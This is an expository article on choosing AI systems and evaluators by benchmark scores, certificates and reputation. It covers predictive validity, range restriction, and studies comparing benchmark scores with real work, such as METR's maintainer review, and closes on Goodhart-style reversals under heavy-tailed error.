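# Choosing AI systems and evaluators by benchmark scores, certificates and reputation

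## What a proxy signal is and how much it can help a choice

Like an employer, anyone choosing an AI system or an evaluator of AI systems has difficulty judging ability in advance. A proxy signal is something easier to observe, such as a test score, a certificate or a good reputation, that the chooser uses in place of that ability. The criterion is the performance the chooser wants. Statisticians and personnel psychologists worked out most of the mathematics of such choices long before anyone applied it to AI.

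Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to search guidelines, fill in forms and summarise records, and has ten systems to choose from. It has no data on how well any of them would do this work on its own wards, but it has each system's score on the national medical licensing exam, so it picks the one with the highest score. The exam score is a proxy signal for the criterion, which is success at the searching, form-filling and summarising the hospital needs.

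*The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (Enda, Saito and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar choice at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan, among three models with downloadable weights that could all run inside the hospital's closed network. On the 2026 Japanese licensing exam, marked out of 500, Kimi K2.6 scored 480, GLM-5.1 scored 481 and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 475. Only Kimi K2.6 could process the exam's images, and on the text-only questions the three scored 369, 370 and 370. Because the scores were so close, the developers chose Kimi K2.6 for its image input, the length of text it could hold and the memory it left for simultaneous users. They then tested it on 180 questions about hospital documents, and it answered 97.2% correctly when it could search the documents itself. They did not run that test on the other two models, so nobody knows whether GLM-5.1,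 which scored one point higher on the exam, would have done better.

### The candidates and the signals

The hospital was choosing an AI system. People in its position often also have to choose an evaluator, a person or AI system that judges the quality of AI outputs. A human evaluator might be a doctor who marks a model's answers. An AI evaluator is usually either an AI judge, which is a language model prompted or trained to grade or compare outputs, or a reward model, which scores outputs so that developers can use the scores to train another model or filter its answers. A single project can need an AI system and both kinds of evaluator. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) used an AI judge to help test language models on reworked exam questions, and checked the judge against Polish-speaking annotators with medical expertise, whom the researchers recruited by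 personal invitation.

The signals are scores, certificates and reputation. An AI system's score usually comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It often appears on a leaderboard, a public ranking by benchmark score or users' votes. Certificates include professional licences and audits of a vendor. Reputation includes a company's name, an annotator's rating on a work platform and word of mouth. These categories overlap. A licensing exam, for example, is a step towards a certificate for a medical student and a benchmark for a language model. The exam may not mean the same thing for both. Clinical work also requires taking a history, examining the patient and deciding on incomplete information, as *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* points out, and a written exam tests none of these skills directly.

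### Predictive validity

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) argues that a benchmark is best understood as a measuring instrument. A score by itself measures performance on one set of data, and any wider conclusion needs further assumptions that somebody has to state and defend. The further the conclusion goes beyond what was measured, the more defence those assumptions need. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The claim that this system can answer textbook questions in linear algebra needs little extra support. The claim that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert needs far more, because "mathematical reasoning" is an abstraction that can't be counted directly, as accuracy on textbook questions can, and needs proxies of its own.

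A buyer needs a criterion specific enough to measure, and "good at medicine" is too broad. In *MLB* (2026), a benchmark built from clinical scenarios, the best score on "smart services" was 61.25, while one model reached 90.64 on medical safety and ethics. A hospital that wants a model for smart services would learn little from its safety and ethics score.

Once the criterion is fixed, the quality of a signal comes down to one number. Predictive validity, written r, is the correlation across candidates between signal and criterion:

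r = covariance of signal and criterion ÷ (standard deviation of signal × standard deviation of criterion)

The correlation r is 1 when the signal and the criterion fall exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 when they have no linear relationship. For AI evaluation, the question is whether a score predicts performance in real-world deployment (*Measurement Without Validity*, 2026). Answering it requires both a signal and a criterion score for many candidates. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) collected such pairs for 23 language models, with commonsense benchmarks as the signal and eight other language tasks as the criterion. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares ranks instead of raw scores, because someone who selects models by benchmark needs the high scorers to rank high on the task as well. Hokkaido has a criterion score for one model, which is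 too few to calculate a correlation.

### What the choice gains

Selection gain is how much better the chosen candidate is, on average, than one picked at random. It has a simple formula if ability and score both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution across candidates and move together in the usual straight-line way. A system that scores z standard deviations above average on the exam will then be, on average, r × z standard deviations above average on the criterion. (The pull back towards the average is the idea behind shrinkage.) The buyer takes the top scorer, so z is however far above average the best of n candidates tends to score. Hence:

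expected gain = r × expected standard score of the top candidate × standard deviation of ability

*Concomitants of Multivariate Order Statistics With Application to Judgment Poststratification* (Wang, Stokes and colleagues, 2006) derives a general version for any number of signals, with hiring as a running example. Breeders use the same relation. *Resource Allocation for Maximizing Prediction Accuracy and Genetic Gain of Genomic Selection* gives the response to selection as the product of selection intensity, accuracy (the correlation between estimated and true value) and the standard deviation of breeding values.

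For ten candidates, the expected top score is 1.54 standard deviations above average. If r = 0.5, the gain is 0.5 × 1.54, or about 0.77 standard deviations of ability. If the systems on the market succeed at 70% of the hospital's tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, choosing by exam yields a system that succeeds about 74.6% of the time. Choosing by true ability would yield about 79.2%.

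So an exam with a validity of 0.5 gives half the gain that perfect knowledge would. The gain is proportional to r, not to its square, so people who square the correlation and conclude that such an exam "explains only 25% of the variance" undervalue it for this purpose. The gain grows slowly with the number of candidates. The expected top score is 0.85 for three candidates, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty, so doubling a list of ten adds about a fifth to the gain, roughly as much as raising r from 0.5 to 0.6. If the candidates barely differ on the criterion, no signal can improve the choice much.

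These figures are averages, but a hospital chooses only once. Under the same assumptions, with r = 0.5 and ten candidates, the system that scores highest on the exam is worse than the average system about one time in five. The assumptions also slightly overstate how much the exam helps, because ten systems are seldom ten independent draws. Several may come from one vendor or descend from one base model. Gevers and Daelemans account for this by predicting each family of models from the other five families. Under some conditions r is negative, and the top scorer is then a worse choice, on average, than a random pick.

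Often the decision is between two finalists, and then a probability is easier to use than a gain. If two candidates are drawn at random from a normal population, the chance that the higher scorer is truly better is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, introduced this way of reading a correlation. His illustration, which Wuensch (2015), in *CL*, repeats, uses Karl Pearson's old data on the heights of fathers and sons, where r = 0.40: if Joe is taller than Sam, there is a 63% chance that Joe's son is taller than Sam's son. The same figure is the chance that a candidate with an above-average score has above-average ability.

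| r | Chance that the higher scorer of two is better | Gain, best of 3 (standard deviations) | Gain, best of 10 (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56% | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| 0.4 | 63% | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 0.68 | 1.23 |
| 1.0 | 100% | 0.85 | 1.54 |

A coin flip picks the better of the two 50% of the time, so 67% at r = 0.5 is only a modest improvement, even though many testers would be pleased with a signal that strong. Even at r = 0.8, the higher scorer is the weaker of the two one time in five.

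### Why validity falls among the leaders

The figures above hold for candidates from the whole range of ability, but buyers usually compare only the top few candidates on a leaderboard. Among those, the same exam has a lower r. This fall in correlation when only similar candidates are compared is called range restriction.

Graduate admissions are the standard example. A university wants to know how well the Graduate Record Examination predicts success among its applicants, but it sees the later results only of those it admitted, whose scores are higher and closer together. Hunter, Schmidt and Le (2006), in *Implications of Direct and Indirect Range Restriction for Meta-Analysis Methods and Findings*, give the formula for the case where the selection was on the score itself. Write u for the standard deviation of scores in the narrow group divided by that in the full group. Then

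restricted r = u × r ÷ √(1 + (u² − 1) × r²)

An excellent exam might have r = 0.8 across all candidates. If scores on the shortlist spread only a third as widely, the numerator is 0.267 and the denominator 0.657, so the correlation on the shortlist is about 0.41. The chance that the higher scorer of two candidates is better drops from 80% to about 63%. This is a severe cut, equivalent to keeping about the top 2% of a normal population. Keeping the top 10% leaves about 41% of the spread and a correlation of about 0.48.

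Real scores behave much as the formula predicts. *Direct Selection*, a textbook chapter, uses data on people who took both of the main American college admission tests, the SAT and the ACT. The two tests correlate at 0.66 across the full group. Among those who scored above 1200 on the SAT, whose scores are about half as spread out, the correlation is 0.43, and the formula predicts 0.41.

A ten-point lead on the exam predicts the same expected advantage among shortlisted systems as among unselected ones. But the shortlisted systems' scores are closer together, while the part of ability that the exam doesn't measure varies as much as ever. Picking the top scorer from ten shortlisted systems therefore yields roughly a third of the gain from picking the top scorer from ten unselected ones.

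This is common with AI systems. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports that frontier models routinely exceed 90% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and that the test no longer separates the leading ones. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) defines this saturation as a reduced range for telling apart the models of interest, and warns that small score differences may then be no larger than the effects of prompt wording or test procedure. Hokkaido's three candidates were in this position, with scores within six points of each other out of 500.

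One mistake is to assume that a correlation found across a wide pool will hold within a shortlist. The 23 models that Gevers and Daelemans tested range from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, so a buyer choosing among three of the largest should expect the same benchmarks to predict less. The opposite mistake is to decide that a benchmark is worthless because its scores predict little among the top five systems, when it may still be very good at weeding out the bottom fifty. Correcting a correlation for the narrower range is also harder when the shortlist was chosen by something merely related to the score, such as price or reputation. Hunter and colleagues estimate that earlier research understated the correlation between general mental ability and job performance by about 25% because it applied the formula for direct selection on test scores to cases of indirect selection.

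### Wrong level and wrong order

A signal can misstate how able the candidates are or rank them in the wrong order, and these errors have different effects. Adding twenty points to every system's exam score changes neither the scores' correlation with the criterion nor the ranking, so the hospital still picks the same system. But the hospital may be quite wrong about whether that system is good enough to use.

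AI evaluators' scores for research papers are a fairly clear example of a signal that may help to rank options but shouldn't be read as the grade each one deserves. *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* (2025) treats the models' individual scores as inaccurate and reports only rank correlations. Averaging five scores from a model gave a higher rank correlation than a single score in all 16 settings tested.

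A test format that inflates scores can also distort comparisons between models. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports that mean accuracy across its models fell from 82.3% to 50.9% when the answer choices were withheld from medical questions. If every model had lost the same 31 points, only the level of their scores would have been in doubt. But the multiple-choice format had inflated some models' scores more than others, and the two largest drops were in the medically specialised models, which a hospital might be inclined to favour.

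A benchmark can rank systems in the wrong order simply because of how they format their answers. In the Hokkaido comparison, GLM-5.1 scored 0.432 on a Japanese test of mathematical word problems, against 0.904 for Kimi K2.6 and 0.884 for DeepSeek V3.2. Enda and colleagues found that on 127 of the 250 questions, GLM-5.1 had left out the box that the grading program requires around a final answer. In 115 of those cases, the last number it wrote was correct. Credit for those answers would raise its score to about 0.892 and move it from a distant last place to second.

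Scores that are all too high or too low don't affect the choice between candidates if their order is right, but they can spoil the earlier decision of whether to adopt any of them. Neither r nor the gain formula helps with that decision, because both only compare candidates with one another. Suppose the imagined hospital needs a system that succeeds at 90% of its tasks. If the candidates average 70% with a standard deviation of 6 points, even a perfect choice among ten would be expected to reach only about 79%, so the hospital should probably buy none. An exam on which all ten score above 90% could rank them well and still give no sign of this shortfall.

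## What benchmark scores predict about AI systems

An AI system's score on one benchmark predicts its scores on others fairly well. It is much less clear how well benchmark scores predict performance on useful work, because few researchers have scored the same systems on both.

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, makes probably the strongest case for benchmarks, although he is also one of their critics. He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning", according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). According to statistical theory, test data should be kept locked away. Researchers instead put it online and competed on it for years, which should have made the results worthless, but the models they picked this way were better. Hardt's explanation is that scores don't carry over from one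 dataset to another, but the ranking of models largely does. Someone choosing between systems mainly needs the ranking.

### The evidence from ImageNet

Most of the support for this comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes that dominated research on image recognition in the 2010s. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a second test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could, with photographs from the same website and a similar period. They then ran existing models on both sets. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the order of the models hardly changed. AlexNet, the network that had set off the boom in 2012, came 64th on both. A straight line described the relationship well:

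new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

The slope is slightly above 1, so the better models lost slightly less accuracy. If years of competition had only fitted the later models to the quirks of the old test, they should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues think accuracy fell because the new photographs were a little harder.

The order was less stable at the top. The model in first place dropped to third, and the one in fourth rose to first. Their original scores were 82.9% and 82.5%, and both scored 72.2% on the new set. With 10,000 photographs, the margin of error is about one point either way, so the original lead of 0.4 points was weak evidence that one model was better.

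In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset as unlike ImageNet as they could while keeping its size. Its classes don't occur in ImageNet, its pictures come from a web crawl, and software assigned the labels by matching captions to class definitions, with no human checking. They trained nine well-known architectures (network designs) from scratch and gave each the same budget for tuning. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but all nine finished in the same order as on ImageNet, a match that random orderings would produce about once in 363,000 tries.

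This impressive result is about designs, but a buyer chooses among finished models that different companies have trained on different data. Salaudeen and Hardt warn against extending the result to benchmark scores as measures of a model's capabilities. Their nine designs also span about a decade of fast progress, which makes them easier to rank than this month's five best models.

Results on practical tasks are less encouraging. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, tuned 19 ImageNet-trained models for each of six tasks with practical uses, including grading eye disease, detecting melanoma and identifying animals in camera-trap photographs. Across all the models, higher ImageNet accuracy went with better results. But among models above 70% on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.44 for melanoma, 0.26 for images of proteins in cells,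 0.17 for camera traps and 0.12 or less for the other three tasks. At a correlation of 0.44, the one of two models with higher ImageNet accuracy does better on the task about 64% of the time. At 0.05, the correlation for classifying satellite images, this falls to 52%.

Range restriction accounts for some of this. Fang and colleagues also checked whether the tasks were too easy for a better model to gain anything, and found that the eye disease task left room for improvement. The winning entry in a public competition had scored 0.936 on a scale of agreement with clinicians. With more training data, larger images and more varied versions of each image, an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 0.896, while ResNet-152, a deeper network of the same design, reached 0.890. A buyer would have done better to spend money on data than on a model ranked higher by ImageNet.

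### Why language models are harder to rank

In the ImageNot experiment, every design learned from the same pictures. By contrast, developers train language models on enormous amounts of text and usually don't disclose what it contains, so one model may have been trained on a type of question far more than another. Hardt compares this to a weaker student who has crammed for the exam. He proposes giving every model the same practice before the test.

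There is some evidence that preparing every model in the same way before testing can make rankings more consistent across benchmarks. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compares model rankings on two sets of mathematical problems, GSM8K and MathQA. The rankings differed when the researchers tested the models without this preparation, and agreed much better after it. On two versions of GSM8K, the rankings already agreed, and the preparation did not change them.

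A company that plans to train the model further on its own data should probably prefer the ranking after preparation. But a company that will use the model without further training benefits from the practice the developer gave the model, if that practice resembles the company's tasks.

Hardt points out that adding weak models to a popular leaderboard that combines many benchmarks can change the order of the leading models, even though those models have not changed.

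### How well benchmarks predict one another

Someone who knows a language model's scores on some benchmarks can estimate much of how it would score on others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 recent models on 133 benchmarks, covering 23.3% of the possible combinations. Among models and benchmarks with complete data, two numbers per model accounted for more than 90% of the variation in scores.

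BenchPress is a program that estimates models' missing benchmark scores. To test it, its developers hid about half of each model's known scores and had BenchPress predict them. For pairs of models on the same benchmark, it predicted the correct order 83.8% of the time, rising to 92.1% when the true scores were at least five points apart (both figures are medians across benchmarks). If abilities follow a normal distribution, ordering 83.8% of pairs correctly corresponds to a correlation (r) of about 0.87.

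The models in this test average 31 known scores each, so BenchPress still had about 15 per model to use. In a harder test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the scores of 27 newly released models using only data on older models and a few scores for each new one. The typical error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten, although these figures count the known scores as predictions with no error.

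BenchPress is least accurate on the pairs that buyers also find hardest to compare. It put pairs less than five points apart in the right order about 56% of the time, which is close to chance. This figure is a rough estimate because it treats the two percentages, which are medians, as simple proportions of all pairs.

BenchPress predicts benchmark scores from other benchmark scores, but agreement between benchmarks is weak evidence that they agree with real work. If two benchmarks correlate at 0.9 with each other, both could still correlate with a hospital's criterion at anything from −0.97 to 0.97, so both could be useless to the hospital. The 0.9 does limit how much the two can differ. If one has no correlation with the criterion, the other's correlation can be at most 0.44.

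Scores on different benchmarks might correlate because the benchmarks all measure a general ability that also helps on a hospital ward. They might also correlate because the benchmarks share a format. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that most benchmarks use tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify. Workplace tasks, by contrast, often depend on other tasks and other people, and sometimes nobody has decided exactly what needs doing. Another possible explanation is that developers train for many benchmarks at once. More benchmark scores won't settle which explanation is right, because that requires a measure of performance from outside the benchmarks.

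### Moving to a different kind of task

Gevers and Daelemans moved partway towards such a criterion. In the commonsense benchmarks in their study, a model picks, for example, the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. The eight other tasks also require unstated background knowledge, but in richer settings, where the model must work out what someone wrongly believes, recognise an indirect request or follow the physical consequences of a series of actions.

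Averaged over those tasks, a model's rank among the 23 on a benchmark differed from its rank on the task by 5.65 to 7.26 places, depending on the benchmark and the scoring method. Two random orderings of 23 models would differ by about 7.7 places on average, so the benchmarks did only somewhat better than chance. The average rank correlations were low, from 0.08 to 0.38. For most benchmarks, the top three models on the benchmark and the top three on a task shared about one model or fewer.

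The averages hide large differences between tasks. WinoGrande, a benchmark about resolving ambiguous pronouns, predicted results on the false-belief task well, with a rank correlation of 0.88. For tasks about implied meaning, some of the correlations were negative. Gevers and Daelemans also tested revised benchmarks in which other researchers had removed or reworded flawed questions. These didn't predict the other tasks any better, and a paraphrased version of WinoGrande was a much weaker predictor of false-belief results, with a correlation of 0.35.

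This study is limited evidence for a buyer today. Its models came out between 2022 and 2024, and nine of the 23 belong to two early families, Pythia and OPT, that were not trained to follow instructions. Some of the tasks are also very small. One has 31 questions, so chance can move a model's score by about nine points in either direction, and that much noise would lower the correlation even for a perfect benchmark. The eight tasks are also test sets with answer options rather than work that someone does in a job.

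A competition at the CODS 2025 data science conference used tasks that look more like work, concerning the maintenance of industrial equipment such as chillers. It tested agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) reports that 149 teams registered, but only 24 named teams achieved a public score above zero. Teams improved how the agent planned its work in one track and how it carried out a plan in the other. The organisers scored entries on 11 public tasks, then tested each team's best entry on 11 hidden tasks about types of equipment the teams hadn't seen.

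For planning, the public and hidden rankings correlated at 0.69 across 20 teams. The average score fell from 54.0 to 42.7, so the public scores overstated how well the teams would do but gave a useful indication of their order. For execution, the average barely changed, from 54.6 to 53.2, but the rankings correlated at −0.13 across 13 teams. The public leader fell from 72.7 to 45.5, while two teams that had scored 45.5 rose to 63.6.

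Thirteen teams are too few to establish that public execution scores do not predict hidden performance. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) draws that conclusion, but it calls the result suggestive only and puts the 95% interval for the correlation at roughly −0.64 to 0.45. The public score could therefore be anything from a moderately useful predictor to a worse guide than picking at random.

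Each test also had only 11 tasks, so one task was worth nine points and the leader's drop amounted to three tasks. An agent with a long-run success rate of 55% will typically score about 15 points above or below that on a set of 11 tasks. Every team had to use the same model, Llama-3-70B, so the teams differed only in the instructions and software they put around it. This probably made them more alike than the systems a buyer would compare. The planning result has some of the same weaknesses, but a correlation of 0.69 across 20 teams is very unlikely to be due to chance.

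*Beyond Static Leaderboards* also cites an analysis of six agent benchmarks, in which the rank correlations between benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. Depending on the pair of benchmarks, a buyer who used one to predict which of two agents would do better on the other would be right between 60% and 82% of the time.

### Whether maintainers would accept the code

In March 2026, METR, a research group in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do, published a more direct comparison with real work. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from 12 open-source software projects. An agent writes a change to the project's code, and a grading program runs tests to check whether it solves the problem. (OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this benchmark in February 2026, as Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy* recounts.) In a real project, a maintainer, one of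 the people responsible for the project, also reads the change and decides whether to merge it into the shared code.

METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told whether a person or an AI system had written each one. The changes came from five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Most of the changes had passed the automated tests. In its main analysis, METR assumed that a maintainer would have rejected the rest. A small check of 27 problems supported this assumption, as METR found only one where the tests had rejected a valid change.

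Maintainers don't always agree with one another or with their own project's past decisions. To adjust for this, METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. A merge rate of 34%, for example, becomes 50%.

After this adjustment, merge rates averaged 24 percentage points below the automated scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without it, the gap was 35 points. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even allowing for their own inconsistency. They objected to some for their style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Others broke something else or didn't solve the problem.

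METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The models had one attempt and received no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the change after a review. Better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the old human changes. The study covers one benchmark and one way of running the agents.

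The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, so the gap for current models could be considerably smaller. METR did find weak evidence that merge rates were rising about 10 points a year more slowly than automated scores, but that evidence disappears when the analysis includes only models that were the best available at their release.

METR's figures also allow a rough check of whether the models' ranking changed along with the level. METR estimated a time horizon for each model, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

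| Model | Time horizon by automated tests | Time horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

The same model comes first on both measures, so a buyer who took the top scorer would have chosen well. GPT-5 drops from second place to a tie for last. Estimation error doesn't fully explain the drop, because METR also found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models. The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.46, which means very little with only five models, and METR itself regards the time horizons as imprecise because the benchmark's tasks don't vary much in length. The study is strong evidence that automated scores overstated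 how much usable code these models produced, but only weak evidence that they also misranked the models.

### When a score predicts well

A benchmark is most useful when the candidates differ widely in ability relative to the measurement error. Lee gives an example from METR's own time horizons, which METR normally estimates on a separate set of software tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2. But the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks in the set and METR had too few tasks left that could challenge it. A large apparent lead may therefore mostly reflect uncertainty in the estimate.

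The tasks should also be close to the criterion. Several recent benchmarks imitate paid work for this reason, and *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, reviews three of them. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects, mostly in design and multimedia, that took people 29 hours on average. GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, mainly research and writing, that take about seven hours each. APEX-Agents has 480 shorter tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law. In February 2026 the best scores were 4% on the Remote Labor Index, 74% on GDPval and 30% on APEX-Agents. Because these scores differ so much, "good at economically valuable work" is too broad a criterion, as "good at medicine" was.

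Brand and Burnham expect progress on these benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but this is an informed judgement because they had no measurements of usefulness to compare with the scores. Their main reservation is that the tasks are too tidy. The system receives one set of instructions and can't ask the client what was meant. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index supply only the files the task requires, while APEX-Agents adds irrelevant documents and half-finished projects that the system must sort through. A law firm that wants a system to work in its own cluttered folders would probably learn more from APEX-Agents, and a company that commissions product animations from freelancers would probably learn more from the Remote Labor Index.

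A benchmark score also depends on the software around the model. According to Zeng and Papailiopoulos, changing the test software can shift a model's score on the same benchmark by more than five points. The effect is sometimes far larger. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* describes an experiment on ten industrial maintenance tasks in which Llama 4 Maverick scored between 50% and 68% when it could look up documents once, and about 90% with a tool that let it search repeatedly. With that tool, each task took around two minutes instead of 20 seconds or less. Granite 3 8B, a much smaller model, scored 60% with the repeated-search tool, about the same as the larger model with a single lookup. Ten tasks are too few for exact comparisons, but a buyer who picked the larger model for its benchmark score and then gave it the simpler tool could lose the whole advantage.

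A test can also give a system worse tools than the buyer would. In the first evaluations on the Remote Labor Index, systems had one hour for projects that take people days, and little of the relevant software was preinstalled. Programs such as Photoshop didn't run in one of the test environments. Brand and Burnham suspect that these scores understated what the models could do, although Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4% after the organisers improved the set-up. A poor set-up can also change the models' ranking if it holds some back more than others.

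Finally, a test should include the people who will use the system, or at least people in the same role. For example, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 members of the public descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. They randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any other source they liked. Given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the group not assigned a model.

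These models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at drawing out what a patient has left unsaid. Three models are also too few to establish whether exam scores put models in the wrong order for this use. But the experiment measured a failure that a test of the model alone could not have detected. A score from a test on complete records is a reasonable guide for a hospital whose system will work through complete records by itself, but if patients will type in their symptoms, the hospital needs results from tests in which patients did so.

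## When choosing the top scorer picks a weaker candidate

Bad luck alone often keeps the best candidate from scoring highest. In a reversal, by contrast, a higher score means lower ability on average over some range of scores, so a buyer who understood the scores would deliberately pass over the top scorer. Ordinary measurement error isn't enough to cause a reversal, which requires particular conditions.

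### Why ordinary noise doesn't reverse a ranking

*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains that if each candidate's score is ability plus independent noise, a higher score is good news about ability, whatever the distribution of ability, as long as the noise is log-concave. Noise is log-concave when the logarithm of its density curve never bends upwards. For example, if an error of two points is a third as likely as an error of one, an error of three can be at most a third as likely as an error of two. Normal, uniform and logistic noise are log-concave, but Pareto and Cauchy noise, which produce huge errors far more often, are not.

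*Log-concavity and strong log-concavity* (2014), a review of log-concave distributions, credits an early form of the result to Efron in 1965. His version assumes that ability, like luck, has a log-concave distribution. Expected ability and expected luck then both rise with the score, so the top scorer is still the best choice, even though the top score is expected to overstate ability the most.

This also holds for a cautious buyer, who cares more about how bad a system might plausibly be than about its expected ability. *Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (2026) proves that when the noise is log-concave, a higher score never lowers any percentile of a candidate's likely ability.

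The condition also can't be loosened. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove that for any independent noise that isn't log-concave, there is some mix of weak and able candidates in which a higher score sometimes predicts lower ability.

### Heavy-tailed error

Suppose a candidate is equally likely to have an ability of 0 or 1. To score 10, a weak candidate needs an error of 10 and an able one needs an error of 9. If errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, an error of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as an error of 10, so a candidate who scores 10 is almost certainly able. With Cauchy errors, it is only about 1.2 times as likely, so the score is very weak evidence of ability. Laplace errors are the boundary between these two cases, because each further point of error is less likely by the same proportion.

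| Score | Chance of being able, normal errors | Laplace errors | Cauchy errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 67% |
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 71% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 60% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 55% |

With Cauchy errors, a candidate who scored 2 has higher expected ability than one who scored 10. More generally, Gui and colleagues show that when ability has fixed limits and the error is independent of it, the effect of extreme scores depends on the type of error. As scores become extreme, expected ability approaches its maximum with normal errors, levels off with Laplace errors and returns to the average with heavy-tailed errors such as Cauchy.

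El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study how r, the correlation between score and ability, changes as a buyer becomes more selective. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.) In their main example, ability is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the error follows a power law with density proportional to x^−β. In this case, r turns negative among the top scorers.

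The reason is a property of power laws. If an error is known to exceed x, it exceeds x by x ÷ (β − 2) on average, so the larger the error a candidate needed, the larger the typical overshoot. A candidate of ability g needs an error of at least m − g to reach a high threshold m. Among candidates of that ability who reach it, the average score is

m + (m − g) ÷ (β − 2)

which falls as g rises. The weak candidates who got through needed more luck, and they tend to land further above the threshold. When β is about 4, the correlation among the top scorers can get as low as −0.5.

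El-Mhamdi and Hoang use this to derive a limit on how selective a buyer should be. With r = 0.9 across all candidates, the limit is the top 49%, and taking the top 1% safely would require r = 0.99995. These figures are rough and apply only to power-law errors. With r = 0.99, the limit is the top 14% for power-law errors, but about one candidate in 50 billion under their corresponding rule for normal errors. A buyer with a good exam and no sign of heavy tails therefore has no reason to choose from the middle of the list.

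Heavy-tailed errors can make a score less informative, but if the errors are independent of ability, they can't make the top scorer worse, on average, than a random pick. More ability then always raises a candidate's chance of coming first, whatever the shape of the error distribution.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) allows for that dependence and sorts the outcomes by what happens as the buyer keeps raising the threshold.

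| Case | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | The correlation above the threshold stays positive and expected ability approaches its maximum | Heavy-tailed ability, thin-tailed independent error |
| Benign | The correlation falls to zero but expected ability still approaches its maximum | Normal ability, normal error |
| Weak | Expected ability stays below some limit short of its maximum | Thin-tailed ability, heavy-tailed independent error |
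| Strong | Expected ability approaches its minimum | Heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest for the weakest candidates |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang used "strong" for any case where score and ability are negatively correlated among the top scorers. Under the newer definitions, their power-law example counts as weak, because expected ability falls back only to the average.

The benign case is the limit of ordinary range restriction, and a buyer needn't worry about it. It can also hold when ability and error are dependent. If the two are jointly normal and ability varies more than error, expected ability keeps rising with the score threshold, whatever their correlation.

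A benchmark score between 0 and 100% can't be wrong by 500 points, so power laws suit unbounded measures better, such as citation counts or the outputs of reward models. Gui and colleagues used public data with 32 answers to each question to test how often the answer a reward model scored highest was correct. In six of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, all in programming, the highest-scoring eighth of answers was correct less often than the average answer.

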